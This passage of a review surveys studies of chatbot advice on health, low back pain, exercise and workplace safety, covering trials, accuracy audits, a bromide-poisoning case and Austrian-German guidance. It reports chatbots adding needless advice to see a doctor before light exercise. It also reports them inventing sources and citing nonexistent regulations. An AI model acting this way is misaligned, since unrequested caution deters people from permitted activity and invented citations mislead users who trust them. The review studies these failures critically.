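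In the trial by Breda and colleagues, only 1,228 participants (9%) reported a diagnosis, and some may have remembered it wrongly. The researchers scored the chatbot's list but not what people understood from it or did next, so they measured only the first of the two losses in the Oxford trial. The Oxford participants struggled to choose among about two suggestions, so a list of five could leave many people just as unsure.

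People seem to prefer a chatbot that asks for missing details. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash and with a version that Google had trained to ask for such details, in random order. Participants rated the second chatbot more helpful, more relevant and better suited to their situation. It also showed its best answer so far in a separate column beside the questions, so some of the preference may come from the layout. The ratings don't show whether its answers were more accurate, but they weaken the argument that users would lose patience with a chatbot that asks questions.

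A third approach is to teach the users. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, randomly assigned 2,113 people in China to use a health chatbot with or without video lessons on how to talk to it. The lessons lasted at most 30 seconds each and covered topics such as how to start a consultation. People who had the lessons wrote and received more text, about 1,500 words per conversation compared with 1,220. They also scored higher on awareness of their own health needs, at 2.95 compared with 2.34. The gain was twice as large for people aged 40 and over as for younger people.

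Evaluators scored this awareness from the conversations, so the trial doesn't show that people made better decisions afterwards. Because everyone in it used the chatbot, it also can't show whether the chatbot was better than a web search. Li and colleagues report that none of the chatbot's answers were unsafe or contained invented information. The audits found much higher error rates, so Li and colleagues' checks were probably more lenient.

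None of these three trials repeats the Oxford comparison using a current frontier model. Such a trial would need a control group, a chatbot that asks questions, and a measure of what people decide to do.

### Whether people follow the advice

People tend to act on a chatbot's advice about their own lives, although the Oxford participants often failed to use a correct suggestion. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The 2,302 British participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

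That figure may be inaccurate because it relies on what people remembered and were willing to admit. In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, which suggests that "following" covered some very easy steps. But people didn't follow advice less often when more was at stake. More than 60% followed advice that a model rated as high-stakes, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was.

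The researchers also varied GPT-4o's instructions. Telling it to give actionable advice made no clear difference to how many people followed the advice. Giving it personal details, such as the participant's age and answers to questions about the problem, raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but it suggests that people respond to advice that is specific to them. A chatbot that remembers months of conversations has far more personal information to use.

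The advice brought no lasting improvement in well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. In both groups, people who followed the advice they were given reported greater improvement than those who didn't. This may be because people who are ready to make changes are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

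The health advice may still have been useful despite these results. The trial measured well-being with questionnaires on subjects such as mood, anxiety and life satisfaction, so the scores might hardly reflect advice that eased a sore knee. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how people would have fared without one.

Harmful advice was rare. A separate model checked every reply and blocked harmful ones before participants saw them. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants, or about 1%, would have received at least one potentially harmful message. Instructing GPT-4o to be safer didn't measurably reduce the number of such messages. Ordinary chatbot users may not have such a filter. The conversations were mostly about everyday problems, so the 1% figure is weak evidence of how often people with serious symptoms would receive harmful advice.

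The high rate of compliance is concerning because people in the Oxford trial were poor at telling a chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones. If people are equally poor at judging advice about their own lives, they will follow much of the bad advice too.

### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man whose attempt to remove chloride from his diet ended in a three-week hospital stay. He had no psychiatric history, but he came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things that weren't there. He tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

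The man had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and, having studied nutrition at college, decided to experiment on himself. For three months he replaced it with sodium bromide bought online. He said he had read in ChatGPT's answers that bromide could replace chloride. That is true for some purposes, such as cleaning, but bromide is poisonous if people keep eating it. It was once a common ingredient of sedatives, and in the early 20th century it may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions.

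The diagnosis was difficult because the hospital's standard test can register bromide as chloride. The man therefore appeared to have far too much chloride, although he had been avoiding it. A specific test later measured his bromide level at 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He recovered with intravenous fluids and temporary antipsychotic medication.

The evidence that bromide made him ill is strong. The level in his blood was extreme, his symptoms fitted the known pattern, and he recovered after he stopped taking it. The evidence about ChatGPT's part is weaker, because the clinicians who reported the case never saw the conversation and only heard about it from him while he was recovering from psychosis. They don't know what he asked, whether ChatGPT warned him, or which version he used, though the dates suggest GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. He might also have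 found the same idea through a web search.

The clinicians asked ChatGPT 3.5 a similar question, what chloride could be replaced with, and its answer included bromide. ChatGPT noted that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, although it can't confirm what he was told. The Live Science article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI, when asked about the case, pointed to its terms, under which its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

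A case report can show that a kind of injury is possible and alert doctors to look for it, but not how common it is, because that requires counting both the people who were hurt and everyone who asked a chatbot for health advice. If one in ten million of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users were seriously harmed, that would be 30 people a week. A handful of published cases is compatible with that risk or a much higher one, since doctors may seldom ask patients whether they have consulted a chatbot.

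Unusual injuries are also more likely to be published. Bromide poisoning is rare enough to merit a case report, and a blood test can confirm it. If someone with chest pain stays at home because of a chatbot's reassuring answer, they will look to hospital staff like any other patient who came in late.

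## Back pain and exercise advice

Back pain is the medical complaint closest to ergonomics, and researchers have tested chatbots on it many times. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Low Back Pain* (Tu, French and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies from before July 2025. All but one used some version of ChatGPT, and 20 involved neither patients nor patient records. Most of the models are now out of date, so the older results below mainly show which mistakes to look for.

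### Common questions about back pain

In *Assessing the performance of AI chatbots in answering patients' common questions*, Scaff, Reis and colleagues (2024) put 30 questions about low back pain to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Bing and Bard (now Gemini). Clinicians and researchers wrote the questions and tested them with people who had had back pain. The 120 answers contained 1,069 recommendations, which two reviewers compared with the main guidelines. They judged 55.8% accurate and 42.1% inaccurate, an average of nearly four inaccurate recommendations per answer. The chatbots did best on treatment and self-management and worst on risk factors.

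Between 70% and 100% of the answers carried a disclaimer about health advice. The press release from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024) makes the result sound more impressive by claiming that the chatbots recommended a healthcare provider in 70% to 100% of the cases that called for one. But a disclaimer under an answer about massage doesn't show that the chatbot can identify who needs a doctor. The review by Tu and colleagues includes better evidence on that point, from a study in which ChatGPT 3.5 and Bard did well on 70 questions about the warning signs of serious back trouble. However, answering a question about a warning sign is easier than asking, unprompted, about one the person hasn't mentioned.

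UTS also quotes one of the researchers as saying that the chatbots' accuracy was comparable to that reported by Australian health professionals. No professionals answered the 30 questions, so the researcher is comparing results from different studies.

### Why chatbots blame posture

According to UTS, the chatbots said 88% of the time that poor posture causes low back pain, an answer the researchers counted as wrong.

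The evidence linking posture to back pain is weaker than most people assume, though some studies do find a link. *Postural Variabilities Associated with the Most Comfortable Sitting Postures* (2021) notes a lack of scientific evidence that any specific posture causes spinal pain, and calls the ideal of upright posture a social construction. *Associated Risk Factors with Low Back Pain in White-Collar Workers* (2022) reports a consensus that prolonged sitting at work is not associated with low back pain. *Exploring the clinical utility of postural outcome tools*, a 2025 review, describes the role of posture in back and neck pain as unclear and conflicting, and cites studies that followed people over time and linked prolonged bending and twisting to a first episode of back pain. The claim that slouching at a desk causes back pain is therefore poorly supported, but the evidence doesn't justify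 saying that posture has nothing to do with back pain.

A chatbot can pick up the popular version simply because it is popular. Training adjusts a model's weights to make the actual next word in each text more probable. Suppose the training text contains 100 sentences about back pain that begin "Common causes include heavy lifting, lack of exercise and poor", and 90 of them continue with "posture". For each sentence, the model incurs a penalty of

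penalty = −log(q)

where q is the probability it gave to the word that followed. The average penalty over the 100 sentences is lowest when the model gives "posture" a probability of 90%. The calculation takes no account of whether the claim is true. A careful review of the evidence is just one more piece of text, and hundreds of web pages with posture tips can easily outweigh it.

Rossettini, Bargeri and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, similarly attribute chatbots' errors on sciatica to uncurated training data that often lacks peer-reviewed medical content, and to models matching patterns instead of reasoning through a clinical problem. Later training on people's preferences may not help much, since a rater who also believes that slouching hurts the back will see nothing wrong with an answer that says so.

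The wording of the question probably affects the answer too. A question about what causes back pain invites a list, and most such lists include posture. Text that discusses the evidence becomes more relevant when someone asks whether bad posture really causes back pain. The newer studies described below didn't count claims about posture, so it is unclear whether current models still make this mistake as often.

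Mistaken advice to sit upright is fairly harmless for most people. Sitting upright may be more tiring than sitting as usual because the muscles work harder. The bigger problem is that someone may spend weeks correcting their posture when they would have done better to move more.

### Comparing answers with guidelines

Rossettini and colleagues tested six chatbots in April 2024 on nine questions about low back pain and sciatica. They chose questions on which at least 80% of clinical guidelines agreed. They asked the five newer chatbots each question three times and took ChatGPT-3.5's results from an earlier study. Two reviewers classified the answers as "should do", "could do", "do not do" or "uncertain", and counted an answer as matching the guidelines only if it fell into the same class.

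| Question | Guidelines | Chatbots that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Routine scans without warning signs | Do not | 6 of 6 |
| CT or MRI in the first 4 to 6 weeks | Do not | 6 of 6 |
| CT after 4 to 6 weeks with severe or worsening nerve symptoms | Should | 2 of 6 |
| Belts, corsets and insoles | Do not | 3 of 6 |
| Exercise | Could | 0 of 6 |
| Electrotherapy | Do not | 1 of 6 |
| Education | Should | 4 of 6 |
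| Cannabis | Do not | 0 of 5 (Gemini gave no answer) |
| Surgeon if treatment fails, or at once if the foot drags | Should | 2 of 6 |

Perplexity matched the guidelines on 67% of the questions, Gemini on 63%, Copilot on 44%, and ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Claude on 33% each. Only three of the 29 mismatches contradicted the guidelines, for example when Gemini advised against a scan that the guidelines recommend. Another 13 differed only in strength, as when all six chatbots said that people with back pain should exercise and the guidelines said that they could. In the remaining 13, the chatbot was uncertain.

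Differences in how strongly chatbots recommend an action can still matter. A foot that drags because the muscles lifting it are weak can be a sign of serious nerve damage. The guidelines call for immediate referral, but four of the six chatbots presented referral as an option.

Results were much better in a study that used a rating scale. Safran and Yildirim (2025), in *A cross-sectional study on ChatGPT's alignment with clinical practice guidelines*, asked GPT-4 to answer 20 questions as a physiotherapist would. Four questions were about the spine and the rest were about the arms and legs. Two physiotherapists compared the answers with guidelines and gave average scores of 4.85 out of 5 for clarity, 4.62 for accuracy, 4.50 for relevance and 4.20 for completeness. An answer that recommends exercise slightly too firmly would lose little on such a scale, but it counts as a complete miss in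 the sciatica study.

The lowest score, 3.85, was for consistency when the physiotherapists repeated a question. The two physiotherapists agreed with each other less about the answers on rehabilitation (a weighted kappa of 0.56) than about those on disease facts (0.90). This makes sense, because it is easier to write a guideline on what a torn tendon is than on how to load it during rehabilitation. The same two physiotherapists wrote the questions and rated the answers, so they may have favoured subjects or answers that fitted their own practice.

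### Exercise advice that is accurate but incomplete

Zaleski, Berkowsky and colleagues, in *Comprehensiveness, Accuracy, and Readability of Exercise Recommendations Provided by an AI-Based Chatbot* (2024), scored accuracy and completeness separately, and the two came out very differently. In March 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5 for "exercise recommendations for" each of 26 groups, such as older adults, pregnant women and people with arthritis. They checked each answer for ten kinds of content found in the guidelines of the American College of Sports Medicine. Their two measures were:

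accuracy = items that agreed with the guidelines ÷ items the answer contained = 146/161 = 90.7%

completeness = items the answer covered fully ÷ items it should have covered = 107/260 = 41.2%

The accuracy formula doesn't count omissions, so an answer that covers only one item out of ten, but correctly, scores 100% for accuracy and 10% for completeness. Partly covered items earned nothing in the completeness formula. With half a point for each, completeness would have been about 52%.

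Most of the missing content was what a person needs in order to start exercising:

| What the 26 answers contained | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often to exercise | 2 | 9 | 15 |
| How hard | 2 | 15 | 9 |
| How long | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| What kind of exercise | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Total amount | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| How to progress | 15 | 0 | 11 |

Nearly every answer explained why exercise is good for the condition, but hardly any gave a full exercise dose. When an answer gave only part of the dose, the missing details were mostly about strength and flexibility training. For example, someone with arthritis might be told to do strength exercises, but not how many, how heavy or on how many days.

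Chatbots also have fewer chances to make mistakes when their advice is vague. The 23 answers that included special precautions had no errors in those precautions, but two of the 11 answers that said how often to exercise got the frequency wrong. ChatGPT recommended aerobic exercise on most days to people with fibromyalgia, while the guidelines recommend starting with one or two days a week. Tu and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 wrote a full exercise programme for a patient with a slipped disc. The programme was realistic, but some exercises were too demanding.

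Eight of the 15 errors were needless advice to see a doctor before starting exercise. The guidelines allow inactive people who are otherwise healthy and have no symptoms to begin light or moderate exercise without medical clearance, but ChatGPT told even healthy adults to consult a professional first. This mild over-triage can put people off exercising at all. It is less clear that this advice was needless for cancer survivors and people with multiple sclerosis. The researchers applied the same rule to them, but many are not "otherwise healthy", and some doctors would want to see them first.

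The short prompt probably made the answers less complete. It gave no age, fitness level or goal, and the answers averaged only 259 words. A person who asked for a weekly plan would probably have got more numbers.

### Studies from 2026

*ChatGPT Outperforms Personal Trainers in Answering Common Exercise Training Questions* (D'hoe, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is a recent study, but it also tested ChatGPT 3.5, an old model. Nine qualified trainers each supplied a question that clients often ask and wrote an answer to it. For each question, 18 other trainers and nine scientists graded both the trainer's answer and ChatGPT's without knowing that a chatbot had written one of them. ChatGPT's answers scored higher overall on six of the nine questions, and the trainers' answers scored higher on none.

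One question was how to train around pain. ChatGPT's answer scored 7.78 out of 10 for actionability and the trainer's scored 6.48, with no clear difference in scientific correctness. Safety was not among the criteria, although it probably matters most for this question. The comparison also favours the chatbot because the trainers wrote 140 words on average to ChatGPT's 241, and because a trainer working in person would ask where it hurts. The result doesn't contradict Zaleski and colleagues, since an answer can be better than a trainer's short written reply and still omit half of what a guideline contains.

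Inclusion body myositis, a rare muscle disease of older people, is a harder test because general fitness advice may not suit it. The disease affects an unusual set of muscles and calls for its own strength exercises. In *Evaluating ChatGPT’s advice and recommendations regarding exercise*, Schütze, Shehatha and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT six questions about the affected muscles, strength exercises and avoiding falls. Twelve physiotherapists who had treated the disease judged the answers safe and mostly accurate on five of the six, but at times not comprehensive. Their scale ran from "comprehensive and accurate" to "wrong and unsafe", so the grades don't separate comprehensiveness, accuracy and safety. Six questions are also too few to estimate how often ChatGPT would give unsafe advice to these patients, who fall easily.

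Incomplete answers seem to be less of a problem in a test of more recent models. Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, put 30 questions to three free chatbots in March and April. Lumbar fusion is an operation that joins bones in the lower back, and patients want to know things like when they may drive or lift. Three neurosurgeons, who didn't know which chatbot had written which answer, rated them from 1 to 4:

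| Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Patient safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.76 | 3.80 | 3.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.69 | 3.60 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.84 | 3.81 | 3.82 |

The models have improved since 2023, but the method differs too. A surgeon who rates a fluent answer 4 for completeness may not notice a missing item that a checklist would reveal. Longer answers did not get higher completeness scores, so the surgeons weren't simply rewarding length.

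A major limitation of the safety scores is that every prompt asked the chatbot to mention warning signs and say when to seek medical attention, which few patients would think to do. Even with these instructions, all three chatbots got their lowest safety score, 3.00, on the same two questions, about showering and wound discharge. The surgeons also often disagreed. The reliability of a single surgeon's accuracy ratings was 0.25, where 1 would mean that all the variation came from real differences between answers.

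In *Evaluating large language models as tools for public health education on scoliosis* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), nine specialists rated three chatbots' answers to 20 questions about curvature of the spine, including whether bad posture causes it. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 5.53 out of 6, DeepSeek v3.2 4.86 and ChatGPT 5.4 4.84. Seven of the nine specialists ranked Claude first, but their agreement on the ratings within each chatbot's set of answers was close to chance (kappas between −0.02 and 0.02). The ratings are therefore reasonable evidence for choosing Claude over the other two on this subject, but a parent can't use them to identify which of its answers to distrust.

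Models now differ more in the quality of their written advice on back pain than in their knowledge of it. *Deficiencies in clinical reasoning of LLMs in low back pain management* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 103 multiple-choice questions from Chinese medical exams, and all five got more than 90% right. Their answers to 30 written questions, which three specialists graded blind, varied much more in quality. DeepSeek-V2.5 did worst and made more of the errors that affect safety, such as inventing facts and leaving out warnings. GPT-4o came first, ahead of the newer GPT-5, so specialists don't always prefer a newer model's advice.

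### How CLBP-GPT works

CLBP-GPT is a specialised system for chronic low back pain, built by a Chinese team in 2025 to help clinicians choose treatments. It uses GPT-4 with staged prompts and retrieval. Tu and colleagues list it as a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT 4, but its developers describe no further training, so its weights are presumably the same as ordinary GPT-4's.

It works in four steps:

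1. GPT-4 reads the patient's complaint and picks out key features: age and sex, the nature of the pain, other symptoms, medical history, work and lifestyle, and psychological and social factors.
2. The software uses these features to search a collection of 4,612 research articles and guidelines from 2021 to 2025 by cosine similarity.
3. The developers' prompts take GPT-4 through the case in stages. The first sets out the basic task, the next directs it to the key features, and the last adds the retrieved passages.
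4. GPT-4 writes a treatment plan for this patient.

A warehouse worker might write that their back has ached for a year, that it is worse after shifts and that they are afraid of losing their job. Plain GPT-4 might respond mainly to the ache. CLBP-GPT first has to list the lifting and the worry as features, so the search can return articles on both, and the later prompts highlight them again. This should make the advice more specific, but the first step can't identify a symptom that the patient didn't mention.

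The developers tested it on 80 complaints from a Chinese health website and from hospitals. Three back pain experts scored the answers of four systems from 1 to 5:

| | CLBP-GPT | GPT-4 | DeepSeek | ERNIE Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.38 | 3.98 | 3.83 | 3.54 |
| Relevance | 4.39 | 4.04 | 3.74 | 3.53 |
| Clarity | 4.42 | 4.01 | 3.85 | 3.56 |
| Benefit | 4.38 | 4.04 | 3.86 | 3.53 |
| Completeness | 4.42 | 4.10 | 3.77 | 3.52 |
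| Total | 4.40 | 4.03 | 3.81 | 3.54 |

### How strong the CLBP-GPT result is

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the lead over plain GPT-4. The difference is 0.37 points, and with 80 complaints and the standard deviations that the developers report (0.20 and 0.48), its standard error is roughly

√(0.20²/80 + 0.48²/80) ≈ 0.06

The gap is about six times that size. Bias is a more serious concern, because including more complaints does not correct a biased comparison.

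The developers don't mention a blinded review, so the experts may have scored the new system more generously. CLBP-GPT's five average scores all lie between 4.38 and 4.42, and ERNIE Bot's between 3.52 and 3.56. One would expect a system's scores for clarity and accuracy to differ more than that. The experts may have scored each answer on a single overall impression, in which case the five scales give little more information than one would.

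The four systems also received the complaints in different ways. CLBP-GPT ran automatically through OpenAI's programming interface, while the researchers typed questions into the other systems by hand and copied down the answers. The chat version of a model can have hidden instructions and settings that the programming interface lacks. The other systems also lacked the staged prompts, so the test can't separate the gain due to the prompts from the gain due to the 4,612 articles. To separate the two effects, the developers would have needed to run GPT-4 through the same interface with neither, with each alone, and with both.

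They also describe only one set of 80 complaints. If they adjusted the prompts while looking at how the system handled those complaints, it would probably do worse on new ones.

Nobody rated the answers for safety. A missed warning sign, such as sudden trouble urinating, might lower the completeness score, but an average of 4.40 doesn't show whether CLBP-GPT made more or fewer such errors than GPT-4.

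The gain would also probably be smaller on a current model. Prompts alone can raise ratings, and they seem to help weak models most. Luo and colleagues chose seven questions that had drawn poor answers and added an instruction to state all safety precautions, rely on evidence, admit uncertainty and give actionable details. DeepSeek-V2.5's answers improved on all five qualities, especially safety and completeness. GPT-4o's improved on four but showed no clear gain in safety. The test was very small, with one answer per question in each condition, but it suggests that a reminder helps less when a model already mentions most precautions.

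Retrieval has done poorly in larger tests. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on ten sets of biomedical questions, using four search methods and four document collections. Retrieval typically changed scores by only 1 to 2 points, much less than the choice of model did. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), 18 medical experts examined each stage of retrieval for GPT-4o and a small Llama model on 200 patient and exam questions. Standard retrieval did not reliably improve the answers and sometimes made them worse, partly because the search often mishandled clinical questions. Adding medical texts also had mixed or harmful effects in the MedRedFlag and Penn State tests described earlier.

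These results don't rule out a benefit for back pain. CLBP-GPT searches a collection on a single condition, so it should return fewer irrelevant passages than a search across all of medicine. Tu and colleagues also report a study of 30 cases in which models wrote more accurate educational material for back pain patients when given an external knowledge base. A good search could also correct the belief about posture by giving the model a recent guideline to counter the thousands of web pages in its training data.

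But that depends on what is in the collection. The 2022 study of office workers found no association between prolonged sitting and back pain, but it did find one between back pain and trunk angle in men. It measured posture and pain at the same time, so it can't show which came first, and people whose backs hurt may sit differently because of the pain. A similarity search would still treat that finding as a good match for a question about posture, because cosine similarity measures how close a passage is to the question, not how strong its evidence is.

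## General chatbots on workplace safety and ergonomics

The studies of back pain and exercise mostly tested chatbots' advice about what people can do with their bodies, rather than how they can change their work. There is much less research on chatbots' advice about work, and most of it covers models that companies have since replaced.

### Nine questions about everyday safety

*The risks of using ChatGPT to obtain common safety-related information and advice* (Oviedo-Trespalacios, Peden and colleagues, 2023) seems to be the first expert review of everyday safety advice from a chatbot. The team divided nine topics among specialists, who questioned ChatGPT 3.5 in late January 2023 as members of the public might, asking first whether something was safe and then how to do it more safely. The specialists then judged the answers against the research in their own fields. Most of the advice was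 broadly in line with that research, and the problems were in the details.

The specialist on operating heavy machinery asked about being "fatigued", "tired" and "sleepy", and got noticeably different advice:

| Advice | "Fatigued" | "Tired" | "Sleepy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop until fully alert | No | No | Yes |
| Have some caffeine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tell a supervisor | No | No | Yes |

Company policies usually use the word "fatigue", while workers are more likely to say "tired" or "sleepy". A worker who used "tired" got suggestions instead of an instruction to stop, and no advice to see a doctor, although regular tiredness can be a sign of illness.

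ChatGPT correctly explained that fatigue has several causes, but it didn't tell the operator to find out which one applied. A break helps someone who has done the same task for too long, but it doesn't make up for a night without sleep. The answers included remedies for both, so an operator who followed all of the advice would address either cause, but one who only took a break might return to the machine still sleepy. The "sleepy" answer also recommended fresh air and physical activity, which don't counter sleepiness effectively.

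On burnout, ChatGPT rightly said that pressure at work can be motivating or harmful. It said little about what makes the difference, apart from knowing one's limits and taking breaks. According to research, working conditions also play a large role, such as people's control over their tasks and the support they get. Most of ChatGPT's tips, such as setting priorities and seeking support, were well supported by evidence. The evidence for "learn to say no" is mixed, because withdrawing from tasks can weaken a person's attachment to their workplace.

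The answer on falls among older people listed nine measures that agreed with guidelines, but only two suggested talking to a health professional. Professional advice matters here because the wrong amount of exercise, even walking, can make an older person more likely to fall. The specialist also criticised the advice to review vitamin D and calcium levels, because a meta-analysis had found that supplements didn't reduce fractures in older people living at home. That criticism seems a little harsh, since people can have their levels checked without taking supplements.

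One of the better answers was for someone with asthma who exercises beside traffic. ChatGPT recommended avoiding polluted places and consulting a doctor, much as health authorities do. It also suggested exercising indoors, which could make things worse in a badly ventilated home with polluted air.

### Individual and employer responsibility

Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues mainly criticise ChatGPT for treating safety as the responsibility of the person asking. Two of the three machinery answers didn't mention a supervisor, and the burnout advice barely mentioned how the employer organises the work. When the team asked how to help a distressed colleague, ChatGPT didn't mention workplace support services or the employer's rules on reporting. The researchers cite evidence that shared responsibility for safety works better than individual responsibility alone.

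ChatGPT arguably only answered the question, since people asked what they could do themselves. Someone with asthma who wants to go running tonight can't wait for the government to clean the air. This defence is weaker for questions about work, because the employer controls many of the causes. IOSH's *Smart ergonomics*, a guide from a professional body for safety specialists, lists poor task design, excessive workloads, limited control and boredom as risks. An employee can rarely fix any of these alone.

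If a warehouse worker who packs boxes from the floor asks how to protect their back, a chatbot might tell them to bend their knees and keep the box close. It could also suggest asking the employer to raise the pallet to waist height, so that nobody has to lift from the floor. Raising the pallet would help everyone on the shift, and it doesn't depend on a tired person remembering a technique. An answer that covers only lifting technique isn't wrong, but it may leave the worker thinking that the pain is their own fault.

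The review's method was weak. The specialists didn't rate the answers, so the review gives no error rate. They knew that ChatGPT had written the answers, chose the questions themselves and generally asked each one only once. They also didn't compare the answers with a web search or a safety leaflet.

The experts wanted more detail on nearly every topic, perhaps because experts tend to notice what an answer leaves out about their own subject. They also worried that an average of 7.3 recommendations per question could overwhelm people. Both complaints are reasonable, but a chatbot can satisfy both only by putting the most important advice first. The review is most useful as a list of faults to look for in newer models.

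### Two studies in occupational medicine

Occupational medicine deals with illness caused by work, and it depends heavily on national law. Padovan, Cosci and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT in Occupational Medicine*, compared answers from ChatGPT and from physicians to questions about Italy's workplace safety law. They also tested ChatGPT with retrieval, which supplied passages from the law along with each question. The average ratings, out of 5, were:

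| | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 4.04 | 3.66 |
| ChatGPT with passages from the law | 3.63 | 3.62 |
| ChatGPT alone | 3.09 | 3.16 |

Retrieval closed more than half of the accuracy gap and nearly all of the completeness gap. It helped more here than in most of the medical tests described earlier, probably because a single document contained the answers. Even with retrieval, however, ChatGPT put the hepatitis B virus in "class D" instead of class 3 and cited a section on work in high-pressure environments that the law doesn't contain.

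*Comparison of ChatGPT and Internet Research for Clinical Research and Decision-Making* (Weuthen, Otte and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 56 physicians and medical students in Germany. One group could question GPT-4 Turbo through a chat window, while the other used its normal tools, mainly Google and medical websites. Both groups worked on up to three cases of lung disease, based on real patients, and had to decide whether to report each as an occupational disease. Such a report can lead to official recognition that the patient's work caused the illness.

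ChatGPT helped people find facts. In the first case, a gardener with asbestos-related changes in the lining of the lungs, its users named an average of 2.5 substances that can cause such changes, compared with 1.8 in the other group. But people who did their own research made better decisions about reporting:

| Patient | Correct decision with ChatGPT | Correct decision with own research |
|---|---|---|
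| Gardener exposed to asbestos | 7 of 22 | 14 of 19 |
| Metal-plating worker with an allergy | 15 of 18 | 13 of 14 |
| Dental technician with beryllium disease | 9 of 15 | 11 of 13 |

Only the difference in the gardener's case was statistically significant. In that case, the odds of a correct decision were (14/5) ÷ (7/15) = 6 times as high for people who did their own research as for those who used ChatGPT. One sentence in the paper attributes this advantage to ChatGPT, but the counts show the opposite.

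Weuthen and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT gave people a definite yes or no, while those who searched for themselves had to weigh the evidence. ChatGPT's training data probably also contained little about German occupational disease law. In the beryllium case, ChatGPT regularly rejected all the listed disease codes, although one was correct, and it invented sources. Even so, ChatGPT users gained more confidence in their knowledge of the field than those who searched for themselves.

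The trial was small, and only half the participants completed all three cases. Students made up 78% of the ChatGPT group but 52% of the other group, which may explain part of the difference in decisions. The researchers also compared the groups on many questions, so one or two differences could be due to chance. Still, the result resembles the Oxford trial's, where access to a knowledgeable chatbot didn't improve decisions. These participants had medical training, so a worker wondering whether their cough comes from the workshop would probably find the decision even harder.

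### Why measurements matter

Ergonomic advice often depends on measurements, and a chatbot without a camera or sensors can't see the chair, the height of the screen or the load. The strain from holding a box, for example, depends on its distance from the body as well as its weight, and holding it twice as far from the lower back doubles the turning force it exerts there. Someone who types "is 12 kg too heavy to lift?" hasn't told the chatbot that distance.

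Ferrara (2024), in *Large Language Models for Wearable Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, describes a case study by Alireza Mortezapour in which detailed, specific prompts led to more accurate and useful ergonomic advice. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single case study and Ferrara doesn't reproduce the answers. Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues got more specific answers when they added details, but they point out that lay people may not know which details to add.

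An invented example shows how much can change. Someone asks, "How high should my office chair be?"

| What the person adds | What a good answer could say |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Keep your feet flat on the floor and your elbows level with the keys. |
| "The keys are 75 cm above the floor. My elbows are at 65 cm when my feet are flat." | Raise the chair by 10 cm and use a 10 cm footrest. Your eyes will be 10 cm higher too, so check the screen. |
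| The same measurements, and "I can adjust the desk." | Lower the desk by 10 cm and leave the chair as it is. |
| The same measurements, and "The desk is fixed and four of us share it." | Use the footrest for now, and ask your employer for an adjustable desk. |

The first answer is standard advice, but this person can't follow it. With their feet flat on the floor, their elbows are 10 cm below the keys, and raising the chair lifts their feet off the floor. They may conclude that they are sitting badly when the desk is too high for them. A chatbot could find this out by asking for two measurements, which take a minute with a tape measure.

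The answer's accuracy depends on the measurements. If the person slumped while measuring and their elbows are really at 69 cm, the chair needs to rise by 6 cm, not 10. A good answer would therefore explain how to measure and suggest adjusting the chair by feel afterwards. Exact numbers can also make advice look more scientific than it is, since the evidence that one correct posture prevents back pain is poor. Some useful advice needs no measurements, such as IOSH's recommendation to move every 30 to 60 minutes.

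### Official guidance from Austria and Germany

AUVA's *Chatbots im Arbeitsschutz* (2025) is a guide to using chatbots for safety at work. AUVA is Austria's workers' compensation board, and it wrote the guide with BAuA, Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. They wrote it for safety professionals and make five main recommendations:

- Follow the employer's rules on chatbots.
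- Don't enter personal data or internal company information.
- Consider beforehand what the chatbot would add and what a wrong answer could cause.
- Use it on subjects you know well enough to check the answer for errors and omissions.
- Describe the situation precisely, without steering the answer.

AUVA contrasts an open question about preventing accidents from falling objects with one about whether safety shoes can help. The second question is more specific, but it draws attention away from measures that would stop the objects falling. A better question would therefore be specific about the workplace and leave the solution open.

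The guide's examples, from 2024 and early 2025, show why chatbot answers need checking. When ChatGPT listed arguments for protecting construction workers' skin, the answer looked complete but left out skin cancer caused by sunlight. When asked about the minimum tread depth for winter tyres in Austria, it gave 1.6 mm. The user asked whether it was sure, and it corrected the figure to 4 mm but cited a regulation that doesn't exist. An obvious follow-up question exposed the tyre error, but only someone who already knew about the risk from sunlight would have noticed the omission.

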